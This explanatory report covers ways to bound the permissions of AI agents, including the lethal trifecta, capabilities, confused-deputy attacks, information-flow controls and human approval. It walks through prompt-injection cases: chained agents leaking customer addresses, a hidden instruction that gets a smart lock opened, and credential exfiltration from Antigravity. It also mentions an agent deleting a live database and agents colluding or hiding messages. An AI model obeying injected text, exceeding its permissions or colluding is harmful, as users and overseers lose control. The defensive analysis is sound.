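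Even for clearer requests, models write policies that are good but not reliable. In Shi and colleagues' tests, fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded whichever model wrote the policies. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests agents whose software enforces a policy while the model is still producing its answer, and compares ideal policies with ones that a language model selected. No adapted attack succeeded against the ideal policies, but attackers breached about 10% of the banking scenarios, and none in the other three settings, when the model selected the policies. The enforcement was the same in both cases, so the breaches came from the choice of policy.

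The main alternative is for people to write the policies, which takes time and must be redone for each new kind of agent. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compares its method with Progent on agents for GitHub, shopping and everyday errands. Progent's published policies didn't cover these three agents, so the researchers had to write one for each by hand.

In the loss inequality, the permitted number of actions and the largest loss from each are fixed. If a model sets them in a new policy for every task, the limit on losses is only as reliable as the model. Progent lets people write a general policy that takes priority over the model's. The retailer could forbid any refund above $100 or to a card other than the one on the order, and let a model choose narrower limits for each request. Even if the model made a mistake, the agent could pay no more than $100 per refund.

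A general assistant benefits less from this arrangement. Its owner might want it to pay rent this week and book a family holiday the next, so a fixed limit would have to allow payments of several thousand dollars to recipients nobody could list in advance. The model would have to supply the tighter limits that would protect her on an ordinary day.

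## How do separately harmless permissions combine?

Policy writers usually judge permissions one at a time. Reading customer mail, looking up an order, or sending a reply can't leak anyone's address on its own, but an agent that can do all three could leak the whole customer list. A review that approves each permission separately would miss this danger.

The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of permissions. Suppose a company has 30 tools, of which 10 read text from strangers, 10 read private data and 10 send data outside the company. Checking each tool separately takes 30 reviews, but there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways to choose one tool of each kind. An agent with any of these sets can read an attacker's instruction, fetch private data and send it out.

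### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker who gets text in front of such an agent can instruct it to fetch the private data and send it out. The agent may comply, because a language model receives the user's instructions and the attacker's text as one sequence and can't reliably tell which to follow.

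An agent can easily acquire these abilities without anyone intending it. A tool that reads email provides both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to the inbox. Any tool that makes a web request can carry data out, even if it only loads an image. One connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, provided all three abilities. It could read public bug reports, which an attacker could file, read private code, and propose changes in a way that exposed that code.

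Willison lists similar flaws in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. But when users combine tools from several suppliers, no single company can block that route for them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule based partly on Willison's warning. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

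- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta gives three hypothetical examples of agents that follow the rule.

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How its designers restrict the other one |
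|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't visit web addresses it made up |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the agent has little access to private information |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | Software filters the data the agent reads according to who wrote it |

An agent can sometimes change which two properties it has partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. An instruction it picked up on the web could still mislead it, but could no longer make it send anything out.

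Property C is broader than Willison's third ability because it includes changes such as deleting files. An agent can still cause serious damage while following the rule. The Replit agent deleted a live database without reading any text from an attacker, so it would have needed only B and C. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and recommends using it alongside least privilege.

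The rule is also hard to apply when several agents work together. The refund service's payment agent never opens a customer's email, but it acts on information that came from one. The payment agent has all three properties if text derived from an email still counts as untrustworthy, but only two if the rule considers just the agent's own tools.

### The refund service as a graph

A graph shows how the abilities of separate agents combine. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can send the second text. In the refund service, the arrows run from the mail agent to the records agent and from there to the payment agent. If own(*i*) is the set of abilities that agent *i* has through its tools, then the abilities it can reach are

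$$\mathrm{reach}(i) = \mathrm{own}(i) \,\cup \bigcup_{j \text{ reachable from } i} \mathrm{own}(j).$$

| Agent | Own ability | Reach | Reach without the arrow from records to payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Untrusted content | Untrusted content, private data, outside communication | Untrusted content, private data |
| Records | Private data | Private data, outside communication | Private data |
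| Payment | Outside communication | Outside communication | Outside communication |

No single agent has the whole trifecta, but the three together do. A fraudster could claim a refund and add that the reply must include the address on another customer's order. If the mail agent includes this instruction in its summary, the records agent may look up the address and the payment agent may send it, without any agent exceeding its own permissions.

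Adding one arrow that lets the payment agent ask the mail agent to clarify a request creates a loop, and all three agents can then reach the whole trifecta. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a similar weakness in a real product. The security company PromptArmor showed that a hostile web page could make Google's coding tool Antigravity collect a user's credentials and code, then send them out through a separate browser agent.

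Removing the arrow from the records agent to the payment agent breaks the path (see the last column of the table), but the payment agent would then not receive information on which refunds to pay. Removing the arrow from the mail agent to the records agent would also break the path, but customers could no longer claim refunds by email.

The retailer could instead restrict what each agent can pass to the next. Software between the mail agent and the records agent could pass on only an order number and one of three reasons: broken, late or wrong item. An email could still affect which order the records agent looks up, but it couldn't carry an instruction to disclose an address. The records agent could then send the payment agent only the order number and a yes or no. The payment agent couldn't reveal the address because it would never receive it, and the payment software can look up the price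 and the card itself.

A fixed format also limits hidden communication. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, so 50 answers a day carry at most 50 bits, or about ten letters of text. This limit holds even if nobody recognises the hidden message, but it assumes that the agents can't signal through anything else, such as the timing of their answers.

Another option is a program that reads free text and rejects suspicious messages. Willison is sceptical of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls 95% a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying until a message gets through.

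Reach overstates the danger in some systems because it doesn't account for the order of the arrows. Suppose the arrows ran from the mail agent to the payment agent and then to the records agent, which filed a note of each refund. The mail agent would still reach all three abilities, but private data couldn't get out because no arrow would leave the records agent.

### Building systems from limited agents

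*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) proposes deliberately separating dangerous abilities among agents. It argues that developers should combine limited agents through controlled links instead of relying on single agents with ever broader abilities. It is a position paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it reports no experiments.

Hyland and colleagues define a *bounded agent* as one whose information, architecture, resources or available actions limit how well it can achieve its goals. Whether an agent is bounded depends on the goal. A calculator is close to perfect at arithmetic but can't prove a theorem. They also compare two chess programs. One looks up a stored best move for each position, and the other searches ahead. More thinking time improves only the second, so limiting that time would not restrain the first.

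By this definition, every real agent is bounded, so the proposal depends on which bounds designers choose. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that existing theory doesn't show which resource limits would produce a desired set of abilities. Limits on information and permissions are easier to choose because a designer can state directly what an agent may read or do.

The safety argument concerns harms that require several abilities at once, such as leaking private data. If one agent has all of them, deceiving that agent can be enough to cause the harm. If no agent has them all, the attack has to cross a link between agents, where software can record, filter, limit or block what passes. The attack then succeeds only if a model makes a mistake and the link's rules also fail.

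However, a guarantee about each agent doesn't automatically provide one for the system. If *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the guarantees for *n* agents and *G* is the guarantee for the whole system, then in general

$$P_1 \wedge P_2 \wedge \dots \wedge P_n \nRightarrow G.$$

In the refund service, the mail agent might never open customer records, the records agent might never contact anyone outside, and the payment agent might never open the inbox or the records. Even if all three guarantees hold, the agents can still pass a customer's address from one to another and on to a fraudster.

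The guarantees do combine if they describe what passes between the agents. Let *X*ᵢ be the set of inputs that agent *i* can safely accept, and *Y*ᵢ the set of outputs that it can produce from them. In a chain of agents, if

$$Y_i \subseteq X_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i < n,$$

then every safe input to the first agent leads to an output in *Y*ₙ. If *Y*ₙ contains no customer addresses, the chain can't send one. For the refund service, the software on each link can enforce the condition by rejecting any message in the wrong format. The argument doesn't cover an extra link that bypasses the chain, or an agent with another source of addresses.

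Hyland and colleagues call for theorems to extend such guarantees to systems with voting, delegation and changing links. Without such theorems, they concede, "modularity is an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee". This fairly describes most current multi-agent systems, in which agents pass free text to each other.

Many interacting agents may be harder to understand than one model, but the paper argues that people can read messages between agents more easily than they can interpret a model's internal calculations. This is true if the messages contain everything that matters. It also warns that agents could hide information in permitted messages or collude, especially if they share training or goals, so monitors need to examine patterns of communication as well as individual messages. Some tasks may also need an agent with broad abilities, and useful abilities may be hard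 to separate from dangerous ones.

The objection about orchestrators is more serious for this proposal, because an orchestrator that sees everything and can direct every agent has the same power as the single broad agent the design was supposed to replace. Hyland and colleagues recommend publishing the rules for assigning tasks, adding independent checks, referring critical decisions to people, and giving orchestrators narrow mandates for routing work. They also suggest dividing the orchestrator's role among several agents or institutions.

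The graph shows that only part of this reply helps. An orchestrator that exchanged free text with all three agents in the refund service could reach the whole trifecta even with no tools of its own. Each of the three could then do the same through the orchestrator, raising the number of agents with full reach from one to four. Removing the orchestrator's tools therefore wouldn't help, and neither would dividing its role among several orchestrators that could exchange free text. A narrow mandate does help if software enforces it, for example by letting the orchestrator choose only which agent receives an order number.

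### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse its permissions on behalf of another agent that lacks them. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, which translates programs into a form the computer can execute, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics and where the company kept its billing file. One user named the billing file as the debugging output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

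The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which it was using. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have protected other sensitive files in the directory. Tymshare changed the system so that a program could choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred solution is a *capability*, a token that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. (Elsewhere in computing and AI, the word usually means an ability.) The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging output. The compiler uses the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler, even if he knows the file's name.

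In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed how the same problem can affect agents. They set up a home assistant in which a web search agent and a smart lock agent could read each other's messages. The search agent came from an outside supplier and contained a hidden instruction to ask, before every search, for the front door to be unlocked. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the smart lock agent received the request and unlocked the door. Prompt injection in a web page could also make a search agent without the hidden instruction send the same request.

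The smart lock agent's permission to open the door was valid, so checking its credentials would not have prevented this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise says that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, so companies' security teams must also verify on whose behalf an agent acts. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to the integrity of information flow, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence trusted actions.

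Capabilities would also narrow the refund service's permissions. When a customer logs in and reports a broken kettle, the retailer's order system could issue a capability to refund up to $80 on order 4471 to the original card. An email might persuade the payment agent to try to refund another order, but the agent would have no capability to do so. The agent could still refund $80 to a customer who had lied about the kettle.

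### Delegation that can only narrow permissions

Capabilities suit delegation because an agent can pass on a weaker version of what it has. An agent with permission to refund any of today's orders could give a helper permission to refund one of them. The helper could narrow this further, perhaps to half the price, but couldn't widen it. If *A*₀ is the set of actions open to the first agent and each later agent receives a subset of the previous agent's actions, then

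$$A_0 \supseteq A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \dots \supseteq A_k.$$

University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, apply this to Hardy's example. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and gives the compiler access to it, so the compiler has only the privileges it receives.

Narrowing also limits what many helpers can do together. If every helper's permissions are a subset of *A*₀, their combined permissions are too. An agent could therefore start a thousand helpers without making any new kind of action possible, as long as the helpers get no permissions from elsewhere.

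If the first agent has the whole trifecta, though, it can give one part to each of three helpers, which can then recombine the parts by exchanging free text. The rule also doesn't limit quantities, so helpers that may each pay $100 would still need a shared budget.

Under a stricter rule, an agent acting on a request could use only the permissions it shares with the requester. The smart lock agent couldn't open the door for the search agent, because the search agent has no permission to open it. But the rule would also stop the refund service from paying refunds for the mail agent, which has no permission to pay them. It would likewise have stopped Hardy's compiler from recording statistics as it needed to, because its users had no permission to change the statistics file. In such cases, a trusted system has to supply the extra permission for a specific purpose, as the retailer's order system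 does when it issues a capability for one order.

### Why no program can check every system

When agents can start other agents and pass on permissions, it is harder to predict who will end up with which permissions. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studied this problem with an *access matrix*. Each row is a *subject*, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an *object*, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. In one example, Sam creates two files and gives Joe the right to run one and read the other.

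| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Commands change the matrix by adding or removing rights, subjects or objects, and a command can require that certain rights already be present. For example, if Sam owns a file, he can give Joe the right to read it. A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands would add it to a cell that did not already contain it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that leakage is *undecidable* in general, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every set of commands and starting matrix, whether a given right can leak. The proof builds a set of commands that imitates an arbitrary computer program, with the matrix serving as its memory. A right leaks exactly when the imitated program reaches a certain final state. A method that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any program would reach such a state,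 which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

It may still be possible to check a particular system despite this result, as Harrison and colleagues explicitly acknowledge. They show that leakage is decidable when every command performs only one operation, but concede that such systems are not very realistic. In such a system, a single command couldn't both create a file and make its creator the owner, because that takes two operations.

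*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects an error in the 1976 proof for this special case. The case remains decidable but NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every example. The general undecidability result also stands. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook, describes a restricted system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976, in which checking security takes time proportional to the system's size.

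A company can also make the problem decidable by fixing the list of agents and resources. With 3 agents, 10 resources and 4 kinds of right, the matrix has 3 × 10 × 4 = 120 possible entries. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2^120 possible matrices, a finite number but far too many to examine individually.

The check is quick if it ignores every removal of a right. A program can then apply every possible command repeatedly until no new right appears, which takes at most 120 additions. Because the commands check only for the presence of rights, this method can overestimate what an agent might gain but can't miss any right it could gain. The retailer would lose the guarantee if it let agents freely create new agents with new permissions.

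Even a perfect check of rights would not detect the leak in the refund service, because the mail agent never gains the right to read customer records and the fraudster never gains any rights. The address leaves in messages that the agents are allowed to send, so the retailer also needs to examine how information and influence travel between the agents.

### Least autonomy

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, extends least privilege to include what an agent might accomplish through others. The theory places a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, then departments. The distance between two actions is

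$$d(a,b) = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)},$$

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a number between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Two actions in different divisions are far apart because *D* = 0. Each extra level that they share divides the distance by four, apart from differences in sensitivity.

An arrow runs from one agent to another if the second can read something the first can write, or if the two can communicate directly. Direct communication creates arrows in both directions, because even a reply can carry a prompt injection. In the theory, an arrow remains only if the two agents' actions span at least a distance *θ*, which the company chooses. An agent's *effective autonomy* consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach, much like reach in the refund service.

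A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may contain two actions further apart than a limit *τ*. The company must have explicitly approved every arrow. Agents must not be able to combine in certain harmful ways, such as one agent influencing the agent that approves its requests.

Parisel applies the theory to an invented company with ten agents, setting *θ* to about 0.219 and *τ* to 0.5. Two agents exceed the limit, each with actions 0.875 apart. Two pairs of agents fail the condition on harmful combinations, although all four agents are within the limit. In one of these pairs, the first agent writes the evidence that the second uses to decide whether to release a resource to the first. Someone reviewing each agent's permissions separately could miss this.

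The calculation is practical for large companies. It compares at most *n*(*n* − 1)*m*² pairs of actions for *n* agents with up to *m* actions each. For 1,000 agents with 20 actions each, this is about 400 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly.

The distance between two departments is a poor guide to the danger of combining their tools. Suppose the refund service's inbox, customer records and payment tools all belong to one department, two levels below the top of the company. The distance between any two of them is at most 2 × 2⁻⁵ = 0.0625. With the values of *θ* and *τ* from Parisel's example, the refund service would lose every arrow and pass the theory's test, even though the mail agent can reach the whole trifecta. A lower *θ* would keep the arrows, but the company would have to know to choose it.

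Parisel acknowledges that the measure has another weakness, which is that reading a database and deleting it have a distance of zero because both actions use the same resource. No experiments have tested the theory, either. The invented company shows what the conditions can detect, but not how many dangerous combinations they would miss or how many false alarms they would produce in a real company.

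### Mandatory rules about the flow of information

Parisel's method examines a system before it runs, whereas SEAgent, a framework Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, tracks information while the agents work. SEAgent is a form of *mandatory access control*, in which every program is subject to central rules that programs can't change.

SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive it is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is private. It also labels agents and databases. As the agents work, SEAgent records every message, tool call and result in a graph, and it checks the graph for forbidden paths before each tool runs. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool whose sensitivity is above low, however many other agents are in between. In the smart home, the path runs from the search agent to the smart lock agent and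 then to the tool that opens the door, so SEAgent blocks the tool call.

SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% for an undefended agent to zero. It also stopped every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent, another collection of prompt injection tests. These included attacks through a poisoned database, which succeeded between about 50% and 80% of the time against the undefended agent. SEAgent's rules depend on labels and paths, so rewording an injection should not help an attacker, but a mislabelled tool could still let an attack through.

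Ji and colleagues used a different set of tasks to measure SEAgent's effect on ordinary work. On the main version of this test, SEAgent was more accurate than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool or at least three, but less accurate on tasks with two. It wrongly blocked two tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered", before trying to record health data or book an appointment.

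These results show little about how the rules would affect a service like the retailer's. One rule blocks moderately or highly sensitive changes that follow from untrusted outside information. Every refund begins with a customer's email, so this rule could block every refund. The retailer would need an exception for messages in a fixed format, or would have to ask a person to approve each refund. SEAgent can do either, but it allows any action that matches no rule, so it would not block a dangerous path that nobody thought of.

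The evidence for groups of agents is especially thin. Ji and colleagues tested the confused deputy defence only on the smart lock example, because they found no large benchmark for such attacks. They also ran a benchmark with several agents to measure speed and completed tasks, but they didn't label the tools or enforce the rules, so the results don't show how often the rules would interrupt legitimate cooperation.

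### CaMeL and the origin of data

CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection from 2025, also restricts what untrusted data can influence, but does so by separating planning from reading. One model plans the tool calls using only the user's request. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts information from emails and other untrusted text. Software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that rules can restrict how that data is used. In the refund service, the plan might be to extract an order number, look up the order and pay the refund. An email could supply the order number, but it couldn't add a step that sends out somebody's address.

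A fixed plan doesn't guarantee that the values in it are correct. Ji and colleagues gave CaMeL a homeowner's request to grant her daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that gave the attacker's ID as the guest's, and the second model extracted that ID. CaMeL then followed its plan unchanged and gave the attacker access.

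A rule against using IDs from guests' messages would have stopped the attacker, but it would also have blocked the homeowner's request, because she had asked CaMeL to get her daughter's ID from such a message. With the rule in place, she would have to enter the ID herself or confirm it before the door tool ran.

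## Who sets the limits, and what do they cost?

A homeowner who has to type in her daughter's ID loses some of the convenience of an agent. Companies make a similar trade on a larger scale, because limits block some legitimate work, delay more of it, and take time to write. Many organisations put off writing limits, and official guidance doesn't require it. Where agents from many organisations interact, there may be nobody who can limit them all.

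### The price of a lower cap

Suppose the refund service receives 50 valid refund requests a day, four for more than $100 and one of those for more than $500. A clerk, who spends ten minutes on each refund above the agent's cap, handles four a day if the cap is $100 and one if it is $500. The lower cap adds 30 minutes to her work, which costs the retailer $15 a day if she earns $30 an hour. But it lowers the maximum the agent can pay out in 50 refunds from $25,000 to $5,000.

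Let *p* be the chance that, on a given day, the agent goes so badly wrong that it pays out the maximum. The lower cap is worth its cost if

$$p \times 20{,}000 > 15, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.00075.$$

That is one such day in about 1,333, or one every three to four years. The retailer can't measure *p*, but it only has to judge whether a disaster is more likely than that. The calculation leaves out smaller losses, which would strengthen the case for the lower cap, and the customers' longer wait, which would weaken it.

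Lost flexibility is harder to measure than refused refunds, because there is no record of the jobs that people never give an agent because it lacks the tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the Gradient Institute's follow-up to its 2025 report, describes how flexibility is lost before an agent is in use. A conventional risk assessment starts with a full list of what a system will do. Nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent, so assessors refuse to approve the agent, and many agents never get beyond the experimental stage. The usual solution is to restrict the agent's actions until it fits the assessment, which confines it to narrow, procedural work.

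In such cases, the company can use the agent only because of the limit. The limit's drawbacks then look smaller, because the alternative is no agent rather than an unrestricted one. Reid and colleagues suggest two other ways to satisfy the assessors. The agent could submit each plan for approval, or build up a record of good work, as an apprentice does. They acknowledge that an agent, unlike an apprentice, can't be held accountable for what it does. A good record is also only a test result, so it can't rule out a rare and very large loss.

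Some limits make an agent more useful. A fixed format for messages between agents restricts what they can pass to each other, but it also shows them what is missing. In an invented example from the same report, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in free text, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the booking agent sees that the departure airport and cabin class are blank and stops to ask.

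### Broad agents for staff, narrow agents for customers

Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and agent start-ups in mid-2026 and found two common arrangements. Organisations give their own staff broad agents for work that a person can review or a program can check, such as code and research. Agents that deal with customers are much narrower. They follow a written procedure, answer only from approved documents, or turn a customer's paperwork into structured data.

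This pattern makes sense because an employee who reads a draft before using it is already an enforcement point of sorts, so the company can leave the agent more freedom. A customer, however, may act on a wrong answer at once, and the company's reputation suffers. But Reid and colleagues found that the tight limits also make customer-facing agents less able to solve problems, and that it isn't yet clear what a flexible, highly autonomous agent for customers would be good for. Even the start-ups they knew of mostly sold narrow agents.

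The report's acknowledgements list only ten people who advised on industry practice, so it can't show how common the pattern is. Case studies in Singapore's framework fit the pattern, although they are the companies' own accounts. Stability Solutions, which builds systems for verifying data, runs 26 internal agents around the clock and gives them as much information as possible so that they can, for example, warn engineers that an upgrade would clash with a marketing campaign. Its first agent for outsiders, Howard, gets only a selected set of data. According to IMDA, employees also read outsiders' messages before Howard receives them. This protects the company's secrets, but Howard can't answer a question until an employee has read it. Stability expects to drop the check as Howard improves.

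OCBC, a Singaporean bank, limits what its AI agents may decide. The agents read customers' tax and property documents and draft a memo on the source of each customer's wealth, but staff check the figures and make every decision. An error in a memo can still mislead a reviewer, but the agents can't open an account without a reviewer's approval.

### How well does human approval work?

A clerk's approval is a weaker limit than a cap. A $100 cap stops every larger refund, but a clerk stops a bad refund only if she notices that it is bad, so her approval makes a loss less likely without limiting its size. If she misses one in five and a faulty agent proposes 100 bad refunds a day, about 20 will get through each day. The retailer still needs a cap on the refunds she can approve.

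Approval also takes time, and the delay grows quickly as the clerk gets busier. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* an hour and the clerk can review an average of *μ* an hour. The average time from request to decision is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

If a reviewer can handle 12 requests an hour and 6 arrive, each takes 10 minutes on average, including the wait. If 11 arrive, the average is an hour. She can shorten the queue by reviewing each request less carefully, possibly without anyone noticing.

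Reid and colleagues call this *oversight saturation*. People come to trust a system that is usually right, and repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skills to spot a mistake. The report recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It also suggests reserving some decisions for people, so they stay in practice.

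These effects are well known from other automated systems, but Reid and colleagues don't report approval rates for working agents. A high rate would be hard to interpret. If one request in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and one who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, to help detect inattention. Few rejections or changes and fast responses may be signs of inattention, but they may also mean that the agent is good and the reviewer is experienced.

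Planting bad requests among the real ones is a better test, because the organisation knows the right answer. Reid and colleagues recommend it, along with comparing what reviewers catch at their normal workload with what they catch when they have plenty of time. By the rule of three, a reviewer who catches all of 60 planted requests probably misses fewer than 5% of bad requests that resemble them, though real attacks may not.

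An attacker can also target the reviewer. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduces a list of security risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. One entry covers confident, polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. This risk complicates a common remedy for poor oversight, which is to explain requests better. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, adds a plain-language explanation to complex commands. For a long command that backs up a database, for example, it explains where the copy will go and that the original won't change. Few users could work this out from the command. But if an injected instruction can influence the explanation, a user who relies on it is trusting the attacker's description of the command.

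Tencent's CodeBuddy also reduces the number of approval requests. Reading a file needs no approval, permission to edit files lasts for one session, and approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. A permanent approval spares the user repeated requests, but it also covers uses she hasn't seen, so CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious. For instance, if she has approved a command that downloads documentation and a later version adds an instruction that writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy will ask her again only if it detects the change.

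### Does every step need a person?

US federal officials at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 disagreed about how much human oversight agents need, according to MeriTalk (2026), a news site about government technology. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let agents do the work and report back, while restricting their privileges and monitoring them continuously.

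The two positions may be closer than they sound, because a person can be "in the loop" without approving every step. They disagree mainly about how far limits can replace a reviewer's attention. If an agent can only read public documents, little is lost when nobody watches each search, but if it can send law enforcement records outside the agency, a report afterwards comes too late to stop the disclosure. Rojas's approach therefore works only as well as the restrictions and Phogat's only as well as the reviewers, and neither can rely on the agent to behave well.

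Dayos, another company in Singapore's framework, combines the two approaches. It scored each type of internal IT request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent resolves the lowest-risk 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For the next 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it finds the likely cause and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the last 10%, which include security changes. Dayos says it saved $121,000 a year in licence fees by replacing its old ticketing software with this agent, not counting the engineers' time.

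The scores are only as accurate as the judgement used to set them. Dayos treats requests for access as low risk and fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. The company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't undo what somebody has read in the meantime. To judge whether an action is reversible, a company has to consider what other people can do before anyone reverses it.

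### What companies do in practice

Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they had to name their two main controls, about a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other control.

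The other three-quarters of organisations may still limit what their agents do, since respondents could name only two controls. Containment outside the agent, which also limits its actions, was among the most popular controls, along with human oversight and instructions built into the AI. Containment may be more popular because putting an agent in a sandbox takes less work than listing each thing it may do.

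The survey also calls for some caution because it is connected with Illumio, which sells software for restricting what systems can reach. One of its vice presidents, Raghu Nandakumara, interprets the results in the article, and Illumio benefits if readers conclude that they need tighter limits. His explanation is still plausible. He says it is hard to decide what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the work that makes it useful, so organisations plan to restrict it once they understand it better but rarely do.

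There is less independent evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. In *The Perils of Agency*, eight of 35 participants (23%) restricted their agents' tools. This is close to the one quarter found in the survey, but that may be a coincidence, since the questions differed and the sample was small. Zhu and colleagues found excess permissions in ChatGPT's Gmail connector. Their evidence is firmer because they compared permissions with functions rather than asking people, though they covered only six connectors.

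Three-quarters of the organisations in the survey reported at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter said an AI system had connected to another system without approval, and similar shares said one had reached data it shouldn't have seen or started an unapproved action. It isn't possible to tell whether strict permissions would have helped without knowing how many of these organisations had them. The organisations may also have missed some incidents, since only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took, although 84% claimed to know how AI accessed their data and systems.

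The easiest way to give an agent permissions is to let it use an employee's account, because nobody has to write a policy. The agent can then do whatever the employee can. Rojas advised against this at the Washington conference, saying he would not want to give an agent his own privileges. Under IMDA's rule, a user can't give an agent more authority than the user has. This prevents an employee from using an agent to get around her own restrictions, but it sets only an upper limit. If a finance director can transfer money, an agent meant only to arrange her meetings could also be allowed to transfer money without breaking the rule.

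A company can write a narrower policy without listing everything first. Nandakumara suggests starting with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would harm the company most, writing down the three or four things that agent needs to do, and blocking the rest. This is quick for an agent with one job, but not for a general assistant.

### Guidance from Singapore, the Five Eyes and OWASP

Singapore's IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026. The first of the framework's four steps is to "assess and bound the risks upfront". An organisation first decides whether a task suits an agent, considering factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether its actions are reversible. It then gives the agent only the tools and data it needs, and plans how to take it offline if it malfunctions. IMDA prefers access controls to written instructions, and recommends more monitoring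 or human review where a limit is less reliable. If the person who should approve an action can't be reached, the software should block it.

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity authorities of the other Five Eyes intelligence partners, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) that the guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents.

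According to a summary in PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes the reasoning that, until security practices and tests mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This is close to the argument for bounding risk, since it tells organisations to plan for behaviour they can't predict.

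On that summary, the Five Eyes guidance is stricter than Singapore's. IMDA cites Stability's internal agents, which have wide access to company information, as an example of varying controls with risk. It also describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, though payroll is sensitive and not low-risk. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which records the agent may use and caps total pay at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits and keeps salaries and bank details from the agent, which works with reference codes instead.

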